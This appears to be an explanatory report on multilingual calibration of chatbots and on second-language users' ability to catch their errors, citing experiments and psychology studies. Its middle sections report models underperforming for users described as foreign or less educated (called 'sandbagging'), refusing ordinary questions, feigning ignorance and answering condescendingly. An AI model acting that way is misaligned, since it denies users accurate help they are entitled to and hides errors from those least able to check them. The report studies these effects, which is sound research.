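| GPT-3.5, self-check | 23 | 30 | 27 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5, stated number | 19 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1, token probabilities | 15 | 23 | 33 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1, self-check | 22 | 17 | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1, stated number | 32 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 38 |

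English has the lowest error in four of the six rows, and French in the other two. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, hardly varied. For GPT-3.5 it averaged 69% in English and 68% in Thai, even though the model's confidence was much further from its accuracy in Thai. A Thai reader who knew how far to discount that confidence could, in principle, use it nearly as well as an English reader, but few users would know this.

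A larger study, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that English had an advantage on both measures. It tested eight families of open-weight models on human-translated multiple-choice questions. On a test in 15 languages, all eight had a higher AUROC in English than their average in the other languages, by 6 to 16 points. Seven also had a lower ECE in English, but the gap varied widely. LLaMA3's ECE was 5 points in English and averaged 23 in the other languages, while Qwen3's was 12 in English and averaged 14. Olmo3 did slightly worse in English, with an ECE of 29 points compared with 27.

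The models also erred in different directions. Aya, a model family designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and underconfident elsewhere. If its wording reflected this, its non-English users would get too many warnings, the reverse of what happened to the Hindi speakers in Krause and colleagues' test. Worse calibration in a language therefore doesn't by itself imply that users of that language will accept more errors.

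A low ECE can be misleading on its own. In Yoruba, LLaMA3's ECE was 8 points, the lowest of any language except English. But the model answered only 27% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%, and its AUROC was 58%. Its ECE was low because its confidence was suitably low for its accuracy. That is better than confident guessing, but a Yoruba speaker would learn little from the model's confidence about which answers to trust.

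English also loses some of its advantage when the questions are about places where another language is spoken. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about the society, geography and culture of places where each of their five languages is spoken. Llama-3.1 was generally most accurate, and its token probabilities most informative, when the language of the question matched its subject. When the model first identified the relevant language and then answered in it, accuracy was 79% and ECE was 10 points, compared with 78% and 12 for the best single language. The gain is small, but it suggests that tests made by translating English questions may overstate the disadvantage of someone asking in Thai about Thailand.

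### Whether training narrows the gap

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Most of those examples are in English or a few other widely spoken languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the token probabilities of three small models before and after tuning them on three datasets of such examples.

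On a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, tuning raised average expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 5 points to 32. Accuracy improved by a few points at most. On a harder test in 29 languages, ECE rose in seven of the nine combinations and fell slightly in the other two. Tuning generally made the models more confident without making them much more accurate, even in languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

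That doesn't mean tuning widened the gap between languages. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's ECE, in percentage points, when the researchers tuned it on the OpenHermes dataset.

| Language | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing | Accuracy throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 60–63% |
| Arabic | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 45–46% |
| Yoruba | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 31% |

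Before tuning, all three models were better calibrated in English than in Yoruba. After ordinary tuning, they were worse calibrated in English in all nine combinations. Arabic had a higher ECE than English in six of the nine. In the example above, tuning concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer options, and did so much more in English than in Yoruba, which would explain why English calibration suffered more.

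Huang and colleagues recommend label smoothing to improve calibration. In ordinary training, the target for each prediction puts all the probability on one correct output. Label smoothing takes some of that probability, here a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all possible outputs, which discourages extreme confidence. It needs no extra data in lower-resource languages, and it cut the worst average ECE from 32 points to 4 with almost no loss of accuracy. But in the table it improves calibration in English and Arabic and makes it slightly worse in Yoruba, so the gap between English and Yoruba reopens. With the other two datasets, smoothing improved Llama-3.1's calibration in both English and Yoruba.

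All of these measurements concern token probabilities, which users rarely see. Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between repeated answers, although it made both better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But tuning improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers, probably because a tuned model is better at following an instruction to describe its confidence. So the average effect of tuning on the words users read may be the opposite of what Huang and colleagues measured. An average across languages can't show whether every language benefits equally.

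Training the base model on more languages seems more promising. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had an ECE gap of 5.5 points between English and other languages. Its successor Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a gap of 1.6 points. Qwen3's developers also used twice as much text and presumably changed other things, so the extra languages may not explain all of the improvement.

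Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration at different layers of the models, which process text one layer at a time and produce their output at the final layer. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the final layer, but in most other languages a layer somewhat before it gave better-calibrated probabilities. The researchers suspect that the final layer specialises in English output. They improved calibration by combining probabilities from earlier layers, choosing different layers for each language.

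A simpler fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fixed number before turning them into probabilities. This makes an overconfident model less confident without changing its answers. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that temperature scaling removed 82–93% of the calibration error of two open-weight models on medical exam questions. Mariya didn't attribute the differences between Arabic and English to language, because the two sets of questions differed in subject, level and number of options.

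The right correction to a model's confidence may differ between languages. LLaMA3 is already well calibrated in English, so a correction fitted to it in English would change almost nothing and would leave it underconfident in other languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes earlier fixes that used data in the target language or small translated sets of questions. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), adding multilingual examples only partly reduced calibration errors outside English.

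### How readers interpret hedges

Users benefit from a model's good internal calibration only if its wording conveys how confident it is. To find out how people read such wording, Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of confidence in the seven languages. They selected 80 answers per language, 20 at each of four levels of certainty, and recruited ten native speakers of each language to rate them. The raters ignored whether each answer was right and used only its phrasing to judge the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to it.

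Two people can reasonably take "probably" to mean different things, so the researchers represented each phrase as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They used a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters, α and β, set its centre and spread. Its mean is α / (α + β), so a curve with α = 8 and β = 2 has a mean of 80%. For each phrase, they chose the parameters that made the raters' intervals most likely:

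**maximise the sum over raters of log[F(upper bound) − F(lower bound)]**

F(x) is the share of the curve below x, so each bracket is the share inside one rater's interval. The researchers then used these curves to convert the models' own hedges into probabilities by matching each new phrase to the most similar phrases that people had rated.

For phrases at the lowest level of certainty, Italian and Hindi readers gave higher probabilities than readers of the other five languages. For phrases at the highest level, Japanese readers gave lower probabilities than everyone else. But at the second-lowest level, English and German readers gave higher values than Italian and Hindi readers, so the differences between languages aren't consistent across levels.

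These differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases in each language, and its least certain Italian phrases may have expressed less doubt than its least certain German ones. The ratings show that the same request for doubt can produce text that conveys more doubt in one language than in another. That matters to chatbot users whatever the cause, but it is weaker evidence that Italians and Germans would read an equivalent phrase differently.

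The number of raters was also small, and the researchers excluded anyone whose attention checks gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. This left all ten raters in English, French, German and Italian, but nine in Japanese, eight in Mandarin and seven in Hindi. The excluded raters may have been careless, but if some of them really read the phrases that way, the rule removed the unusual interpretations that the study was meant to find, and only in the Asian languages.

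The remaining raters still disagreed. For a quarter of the Japanese phrases, their intervals fell into two groups that didn't overlap. One of these phrases means roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Raters seemed to differ on whether such a double hedge signals almost no confidence or moderate doubt. They split in a similar way on the English phrase "I guess d".

All the raters were reading their first language, so their ratings can't show how someone reading English as a second language would treat "I guess". That reader might interpret it by the norms of their first language, take it literally, or skip over it.

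### Why a translated hedge can mislead

A hedge is accurate when the probability readers infer from it matches how often answers with that hedge are correct. Translation can disrupt this match by changing either the probability readers infer or how often the answers are correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's English answers marked "I'm fairly sure" are right 70% of the time, and that English readers take the phrase to mean about 70%. In Japanese, answers with a literal translation of the phrase are also right 70% of the time, but readers take it to mean 55%, so they doubt too many right answers. In Hindi, readers take the translation to mean 70%, but the answers are right only 50% of the time, so readers accept too many wrong ones. A translator might not catch either problem, because both translations could be accurate.

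Choosing phrases by how speakers of each language read them, instead of translating them literally, can help with the Japanese problem but not the Hindi one, where the chatbot needs to express more doubt because it makes more errors. The two problems can also mask each other. If answers carrying the Japanese phrase were right only 55% of the time, readers who took it to mean 55% would be correct, and a developer who changed the translation to convey 70% would mislead them.

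## Experiments that vary the user's English

Comparing languages reveals little about the Polish engineer, who uses a chatbot in English. She might get worse answers than a first-language speaker if the model responds differently to the way she writes or to information it has about her. P(answer wrong), the first factor in the undetected-error rate, would then be higher for people with weaker English, who may also be the most likely to miss the errors.

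Researchers have varied the user's English by describing the user to the model, collecting prompts from first- and second-language writers, or putting mistakes into prompts on purpose. They then graded the model's answers. No users read those answers, so these experiments can't show who would have caught an error.

### Describing the user to the model

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. One biography was of Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" Another was of Alexei, from a Russian village with "not much school",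 who fishes and mends old cars. Their native English-speaking counterparts were a Boston neuroscientist and Jimmy, a Texan who also fishes and mends cars.

On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse when given a second-language speaker's biography than when given none. On SciQ, Claude and Llama 3 also did worse, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p < 0.1). Accuracy fell most for users with both little schooling and poor English.

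Another experiment used two biographies of an American user and two of an Iranian user, with each pair differing only in schooling. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, educated | Iranian, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
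| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score for the less-educated Iranian is alarming, while GPT-4's scores hardly changed from one biography to another. Llama 3 did badly with all of them, including the educated American's. But with biographies adapted from the web pages of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored 89–90% for educated Americans. Its scores for two descriptions of the same sort of person therefore differed by more than 20 points. With so few biographies, an apparent effect of nationality or schooling could be partly due to one particular biography.

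GPT-4's failure rate on SciQ rose from about 4% to 6–7% when the biographies described less-educated people instead of PhD students. The increase was about the same for Americans as for Iranians and Chinese, so weaker English is an unlikely cause.

### Refusals, and answers in character

These accuracy figures count a refusal as a failure. Claude refused 3.6% of questions when there was no biography, 3.0% for less-educated Americans and 10.9% for less-educated foreigners. The other two models refused at most 2% of questions for any group. A refusal can harm users, for instance by sending them to a worse source, but they can see it, so it isn't an undetected error. Refusals probably don't account for all of Claude's decline, since it failed on 31% of the science questions for the less-educated Iranian.

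The researchers also read the refusals and judged 44% of those given to less-educated users to be condescending or mocking. Claude wrote some of its replies in imitation broken English. When asked how to beat inflation, it replied that "in my village" people don't worry about such things, as if it were playing the person in the biography. Other replies in this style were correct, including one that told Alexei the answer was a bar graph.

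Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, found similar behaviour in six models. They put a one-line description of the user before factual questions, and accuracy usually fell when the description was irrelevant. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 40% to 18%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 53% to 44%, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 by 3–4 points. They then examined 2,000 cases in which an irrelevant description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know. One model wouldn't tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question seemed unrelated to swimming.

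This suggests another explanation for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, which is that some biographies didn't fit the questions. A neuroscientist is more likely to ask a science question than a man who describes his fishing and his old car. When one less-educated user asked about ovulation, Claude refused partly because the question was unrelated to fishing, cars and folk music. The main comparison was with no biography, and an irrelevant biography of a fluent speaker might have lowered accuracy too.

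Irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jimmy has the same hobbies as Alexei, and Claude didn't refuse less-educated Americans unusually often. Claude may have reacted to Alexei's nationality, to his statement about his English, or to the biography's broken English. All three occur together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Do newer models react in the same way?

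Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models from early 2024, which their developers have since replaced. MIT News covered the study in February 2026, after its presentation at a conference, and called the models "state-of-the-art" (*Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, 2026). The conference version uses the same models, so it is not evidence about the chatbots people use now.

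Some AI researchers use the word "sandbagging" for a model giving worse answers to people who seem unable to check them. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a test of this that used biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users but did not vary their English. There was no significant difference, and accuracy was on average 0.1% better for the uneducated users.

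Akpinar and colleagues' tests include user descriptions that imply different reading levels. On the biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 41% for advanced readers and 31% for beginners, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% and 51%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5 points lower for beginners on a set of very hard science questions. These descriptions are a poor proxy for second-language users because one of the "beginners" is a young student.

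The closest thing to a rerun on current models is *Remembered as Brief* (November 2026). The researchers added a line to a chatbot's memory saying that English was the user's second language, then measured how often its answers left out information the user needed for a decision. The rate rose by 8 percentage points for Gemini (uncertainty interval 1 to 15). For the other models, including DeepSeek, it rose by at most 5 points, and the intervals included zero. The researchers had predicted a rise of at least 10 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek.

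A stored preference for short answers had a much larger effect, raising Gemini's rate of missing information from 16% to 64%. Second-language users may therefore miss more information because they asked for short answers than because the model has information about their English. An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement. If a chatbot leaves out the risk of bleeding when someone asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the answer contains no false statement that might prompt the user to check it.

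### Prompts by first- and second-language writers

Most people don't tell a chatbot about their education. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a user's writing alone affects the chatbot's answers. They paid 124 people to write prompts for ten kinds of task. Each writer saw the instructions and the intended answer, and aimed for a prompt that would produce that answer. The researchers removed invalid attempts and gave the remaining 12,519 prompts to five models.

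The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tasks with an objectively right answer. The last two columns show the results when the researchers told the model to respond as if to a non-native speaker, though only one of the two groups of writers was non-native.

| Model | First-language writers | Second-language writers | Second-language writers, labelled "non-native" | First-language writers, labelled "non-native" |
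|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 86 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 | 87 | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 83 | 82 | 82 | 83 |

Without a label, the gaps are about a point at most. They are statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen, but a user would be unlikely to notice them. GPT-4o's gap grew to two points when the researchers compared people who had learned English from first-language speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States with everyone else.

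Second-language writers sometimes got better results. When asked to infer the rating a food reviewer had in mind, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time for second-language writers and 77% for first-language writers. It often took first-language writers' reviews to be more positive than they were. On tasks that required a longer written answer, the early version of the study found a slight advantage for second-language writers, and the published version (2025) describes the models as "largely robust."

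The label had a much larger effect on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its accuracy fell to 63% for both groups, so the label caused the drop, not the writing. One reason was that it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, though the instruction didn't mention any of those languages. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes discussed the options instead of choosing one, and the automatic scoring marked such a reply wrong if it mentioned both options. Neither behavior is a factual error. Any user would notice a reply in the wrong language, and some would prefer a discussion of the options.

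The small gaps between writers may not hold for people with weaker English. Most participants rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels, so the study mainly compares first-language writers with highly proficient second-language writers. The groups may also have approached the tasks differently. For instance, second-language writers stayed closer to the original sentence when paraphrasing, which could affect a model's answer without being a sign of poor English.

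### Prompts with deliberate mistakes

To study weaker English, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built the FABLE dataset from real requests people had made to chatbots in Chinese. They had a language model translate each request into English several times, at set levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). Each translation had separate levels for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation and capital letters). One level-1 translation begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

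They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Another language model then rated each response from 1 to 5 as an answer to a good translation of the original request.

The responses largely didn't reproduce the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes. But in tests of three other models, prompts with thinner content, weaker organisation or poorer vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses. That is a disadvantage for someone who wants a job application in better English than their own. Simpler vocabulary could, though, help users understand an answer, and might make errors easier to spot.

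Overall quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-level improvement in content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics. The researchers left organisation out of this analysis because it overlapped too much with the others. One level on one dimension made a small difference, less than the roughly 0.21 points added by a tenfold increase in model size.

But people with weak English usually have several weaknesses at once. The smallest of the four effects is 0.04 points and the largest is 0.14, so their sum must be between 0.26 and 0.46. If the effects simply add up, making a prompt one level worse on all four dimensions lowers the score more than switching to a model a tenth of the size. A prompt at the lowest level on every dimension would get a response scoring 0.8 to 1.4 points below the response to one at the highest, roughly the difference between "average" and "good". Few real users are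 likely to be that far apart on every dimension.

Part of this loss has little to do with English. Content was one of the two dimensions with the largest effects, and the instructions for the lowest content level asked for vague or insufficient ideas. A model can't use details it never received, but the rater could see the full request and mark the response down. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning, so most were close to the original but not identical. In a separate comparison of requests with similar meanings, quality still improved with better content, vocabulary and mechanics. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly lower ratings.

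FABLE also doesn't measure how many false statements a user receives. Its tasks all involve writing, such as drafting messages, editing and composing fiction, and a response can lose points for being dull or short on detail even if everything in it is true. The rater scored accuracy separately, but the published analysis uses only the overall score. That score correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.55).

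Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, kept the content fixed more strictly by putting mistakes only in the instruction to translate ("Tranzlate dhiss from..."), not in the text to be translated. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs and measured how closely translation quality tracked the prompt's similarity to the error-free version.

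| Change to the instruction | Correlation between similarity to the original prompt and translation quality |
|---|---|
| Learner-like phrasing | 0.18 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.49 |
| Both, to imitate a second-language writer | 0.44 |
| Casual wording and spelling mistakes, to imitate a "lazy user" | 0.65 |

These correlations show how consistently quality falls as a prompt gets worse, not how far it falls. Learner-like phrasing had little effect, and with one of the four original prompts it tended to improve the translation. The correlation is higher for the lazy user than for the second-language writer, so some of the disadvantage may apply to anyone typing carelessly on a phone. The choice of original prompt mattered more than most realistic mistakes.

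When the researchers read the outputs, they found that mistakes in the prompts mainly made the models worse at following instructions. The models added explanations, repeated the source text or translated into the wrong language, but the translations themselves usually changed little. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores, however, more often reflected worse translations. An unwanted explanation lowers an automatic score, but a user can ignore it. A translation into the wrong language is easy to notice unless the user can't read the language they asked for, as with the nurse and the Armenian-speaking patient.

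### How far the designs agree

The experiments change different things along with the user's English, and they count different things as a worse answer.

| Study | What else may change with the user's English | What counts as a worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Nationality, life story, relevance of the biography to the question | A wrong choice or a refusal |
| Reusens and colleagues | Culture, approach to the task | A wrong choice or an unusable format |
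| Zhou, Lin and Jurgens | Detail in the request | A lower overall rating |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Very little, but the mistakes are artificial | A lower translation score, including for extra text |

The results are easier to reconcile if the effect of giving a model information about the user is separate from the effect of the user's writing. Information about the user caused the largest drops, of 24 points or more, but only in certain models from 2024. The "non-native" label hardly affected GPT-4o, and a similar label had little or no effect on the current models in *Remembered as Brief*. Developers can probably remove the effect of such information through training.

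An unclear request is a more lasting problem, because even a very capable model can't reliably guess a detail that the user left out. That would explain why Reusens and colleagues found only small gaps among very proficient writers, whose requests were mostly clear, while FABLE's wider range of English produced larger differences in quality. In both experiments with deliberate mistakes, spelling mattered more than awkward grammar. Second-language writers can correct much of their spelling with a spellchecker before sending a request.

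None of these studies had people with intermediate English ask a current chatbot their own factual questions. It is therefore uncertain whether such people get more false answers than fluent users, though their answers are probably somewhat less useful.

### More errors for the people least able to catch them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that these models risk spreading misinformation to the people "least able to identify it". They tested the models but not readers' ability to identify misinformation, and they say that measuring effects on actual users was outside the scope of their work.

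If both claims are true, the effects multiply. In Reusens and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got about 6% of answers wrong for first-language writers and 7% for second-language writers. Suppose, with invented catch rates, that the first group catches half of the errors and the second group 30%. The first group would then miss an error in 3.0% of answers, and the second group in 4.9%. If both groups caught half, the second group's figure would be 3.5%, so most of the gap comes from the difference in catch rates. With a model whose accuracy varied as much between users as Claude 3 Opus's did, the additional errors could matter more than that difference.

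The users who get more errors may not be entirely the same people as those who miss more of them. Many people read a second language much better than they write it, so someone who writes clumsy prompts may understand the answers perfectly well. Others with weak English will ask in their first language, in which they can read the answer easily but the model may make more or fewer errors.

The overlap is probably greatest when a misunderstanding causes the error. Suppose the man who takes warfarin can't remember its name and asks whether ibuprofen is safe with his "medicine for blood". The chatbot interprets this as iron tablets and replies that the combination is generally fine. That may be true of iron tablets, but the advice is dangerous for him. To catch the mistake, he would have to notice, in English, that the answer is about a different medicine.

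## Experiments on judging truth in a second language

The man who asked about his "medicine for blood" and got an answer about iron tablets has to notice, in English, that the answer is about the wrong medicine. Limited vocabulary makes this harder, but reading in a second language may also change how people judge what they do understand. Psychologists have studied this by giving bilingual people similar material in each language and recording what they believe, choose or remember.

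These experiments provide evidence about doubt, which is one step in catching an error. None used chatbot answers, and the participants in most could follow the text comfortably, so the man might not have qualified to take part.

### Less emotion or less attention

A "foreign language effect" is a systematic difference between the judgments people make in their first language and in a second. The best-known case involves framing. People tend to prefer a safe option when they read that 70% of patients will survive, and a gamble when they read that 30% will die, though the two statements are equivalent. In three experiments from 2012, this inconsistency shrank or disappeared when people read the problem in a language they had learned in class, according to the review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026).

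One explanation is that a second language dampens emotion. Words such as "death" and "cancer" produce a weaker skin response in a language that people learned formally after age seven. Readers who feel less emotion may rely less on gut feeling and think more carefully, which should make them harder to fool, at least with falsehoods that appeal to emotion.

The rival explanation is that reading in a second language adds mental load, which leaves less attention for asking whether a claim makes sense. If so, second-language readers should accept more false claims and might also doubt more true ones.

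According to the review, foreign language effects tend to be absent when a problem is emotionally neutral or people solve it mainly with numbers or logic. For example, language often makes no difference when a gamble consists of an amount of money and a pie chart of the odds. Many chatbot errors, such as a wrong date or dose, are also emotionally neutral, so any protection from dampened emotion probably wouldn't extend to them. Mental load could still make these errors harder to notice.

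A weaker emotional response to a second language can also do harm. The review describes experiments in which Chinese speakers judged diseases, symptoms and side effects to be less bad when they read about them in English. A second-language reader might fully understand a warning about bleeding but still find it less alarming.

Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, doubts that calmer or more careful thinking explains much. When a second language made people less emotionally aroused, the drop in arousal usually didn't predict the change in their decisions. They also do no better on puzzles that reward a second thought, such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (The tempting answer is 10 cents, and the right one is 5.)

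In their own experiments, which point to a different problem, Białek and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. Some conclusions were believable but didn't follow, as in "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers". People who accept such an argument are usually a little less confident than when logic and belief agree, which suggests that they partly notice the mistake. In a second language, participants reasoned worse and noticed such mistakes less.

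Białek suggests that a second language weakens intuitions, including the hunch that something is wrong, so people put their effort in the wrong places. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the evidence is limited and comes mostly from his own research. The hypothesis would explain how second-language readers can feel less sure of themselves and still miss errors. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes an earlier experiment in which people were much less confident about their moral judgments in a second language. Lower confidence could prompt people to think harder, but a general feeling of doubt doesn't help a reader find which sentence is wrong.

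### True and false news

In *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*, Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well people tell true headlines from false ones. In two preregistered experiments, 570 proficient bilinguals judged such headlines in both of their languages. Each person's judgments in one language were compared with their own judgments in the other, so differences between people can't explain the results.

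Participants in both experiments found false headlines more believable in their second language than in their first. They found true headlines less believable in their second language in the first experiment, which used international news, and equally believable in both languages in the second, which used more local news.

Muda and colleagues applied signal detection theory to their data and found that in their second language, readers had lower sensitivity (d′), meaning they were less able to tell true headlines from false ones. They found no sign that a different response strategy had caused the poorer results. A reader who only became warier would believe fewer headlines, both true and false. To illustrate lower sensitivity with invented numbers, suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones in her first language, but 65% and 35% in her second. Her d′ then falls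 from 1.05 to 0.77.

The effect of language didn't depend on how emotionally arousing the news seemed or how inclined participants were to reflect. This fits an explanation based on mental load better than one based on dampened emotion, although it isn't direct evidence of mental load.

By contrast, Fernández-López and Perea (2020), in *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does*, gave university students fake news stories in two experiments, and in both the evidence favoured no difference in credibility between a first and a second language. Their Bayesian analysis compared how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", so this is evidence of no effect, not just a failure to find one. In the second experiment, stories that carried more negative emotion were more credible, regardless of language.

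The two teams disagree about whether a second language makes false news more credible. Researchers had expected it to make false news less credible, based on the theory that a second language dampens emotion, but neither team found this. Fernández-López and Perea's conclusion is only about fake news, so it doesn't show whether people became worse at telling fake news from true news.

### Language as a sign of credibility

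People who read two languages equally well may still trust them differently. In *How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation*, Erlich, Aslett and colleagues (2025) studied this in Ukraine, where most people read both Ukrainian and Russian. For ten weeks in 2024, the researchers selected popular news articles within a day of publication and had professional fact-checkers classify them. They then sent the articles to 1,897 participants, choosing at random whether each person read a given article in Ukrainian or Russian. Each participant rated the accuracy of five articles on a four-point scale.

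Participants who preferred Ukrainian were less likely to believe stories in Russian, whether true or false, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Those who preferred Russian were more likely to believe false stories in Ukrainian, though this result was less robust. If the extra effort of reading a less-preferred language were the main cause, both groups should have moved in the same direction. Erlich and colleagues suggest that people may have come to associate Ukrainian-language content with more accurate reporting.

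Across all participants, reading in the less-preferred language had almost no effect on discernment. It may have slightly worsened discernment among those who preferred Russian, but that finding depended on the statistical model used. The fact-checkers rated only 10 of the 50 articles false or misleading, so the estimates for false stories are based on few examples.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is fairly small. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, which combines results from 67 articles, finds that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Suppose a chatbot user accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If she became more doubtful by 0.2 standard deviations, she would accept about 74% and 42% of them, respectively. With 10 wrong answers in every 100, she would reject about one more wrong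 answer and five more right ones.

Erlich and colleagues also showed half of their participants Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips reduced belief in true stories about as much as in false ones, so they made people warier but no better at telling the two apart.

In a Hong Kong experiment, reading in a second language slightly increased trust in COVID-19 vaccines. Geipel, Grant and Keysar (2022), in *Use of a language intervention to reduce vaccine hesitancy*, gave 611 unvaccinated Cantonese speakers information about the vaccines, adapted from the Hong Kong Department of Health, in either Chinese or English. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.22 among those who read in English and 3.04 among those who read in Chinese, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The English readers were also more likely to say they would get vaccinated (39.9% compared with 32.5%), while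 about 19% of each group refused.

The researchers expected this result because people in Hong Kong had formed their doubts about the vaccine mostly in Chinese, and people recall memories more easily in the language they formed them in. The researchers predict the opposite result among people who trust their first language more, as Arab immigrants in Europe might.

Everyone in the Hong Kong experiment read official information, so more trust was a good thing. The experiment can't show whether English would also have increased trust in false information. If the memory explanation is right, English could also make well-founded doubts harder to recall. A patient whose doctor warned her in Cantonese against combining two drugs might be slower to remember the warning when a chatbot recommends the combination in English.

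### Memory for false claims

Some of the best evidence that reading in a second language can help people judge truth comes from experiments on memory. People tend to find a statement truer when they have seen it before. Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues tested this in *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect* (2018) with Hungarian and German speakers who also read English. Within a single session, repetition increased belief about equally in English and in their native language. After two weeks, its effect on the German speakers was smaller in English, which the researchers attribute to faster forgetting. That would protect people from repeated falsehoods, but they might also forget corrections sooner.

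In *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring*, Grant, Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed that people check their memories more carefully in a second language. In their first experiment, 120 Mandarin speakers listened to lists such as "bed, rest, awake" and wrote down the words they remembered. Such lists often bring to mind a related word that isn't on them, in this case "sleep". Participants had a separate column for words that came to mind but that they thought hadn't been on the list. When the related word came to mind, they put it in that column 58% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Mandarin. But they remembered fewer of the listed words in English (48% compared with 58%).

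In the second experiment, another 120 Mandarin speakers watched two silent films of crimes, then heard a witness describe one in Mandarin and the other in English. The descriptions included false details, such as suits of armour where the film showed statues. Participants then said whether they had seen particular details in the films. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Detail in the question | Mandarin | English |
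|---|---|---|
| True, and the witness mentioned it | 75% | 67% |
| True, but the witness didn't mention it | 62% | 63% |
| False, and the witness mentioned it | 60% | 52% |
| False, but the witness was vague (saying "objects", for example) | 43% | 56% |

In Mandarin, participants accepted a false detail 17 points more often when the witness had mentioned it than when the witness had been vague. In English they accepted it slightly less often, and Grant and colleagues conclude that the second language eliminated the effect of misinformation. But part of the reason is that, when the witness had been vague, participants were more willing in English to accept the armour that the question itself suggested. Across both kinds of false detail, there was no significant difference between the languages in how often participants accepted them.

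English did not help participants tell the witness's true details from the false ones either. In both languages, they accepted true details 15 points more often than false ones. In English, they seem to have relied less on everything the witness said, which is closer to a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity.

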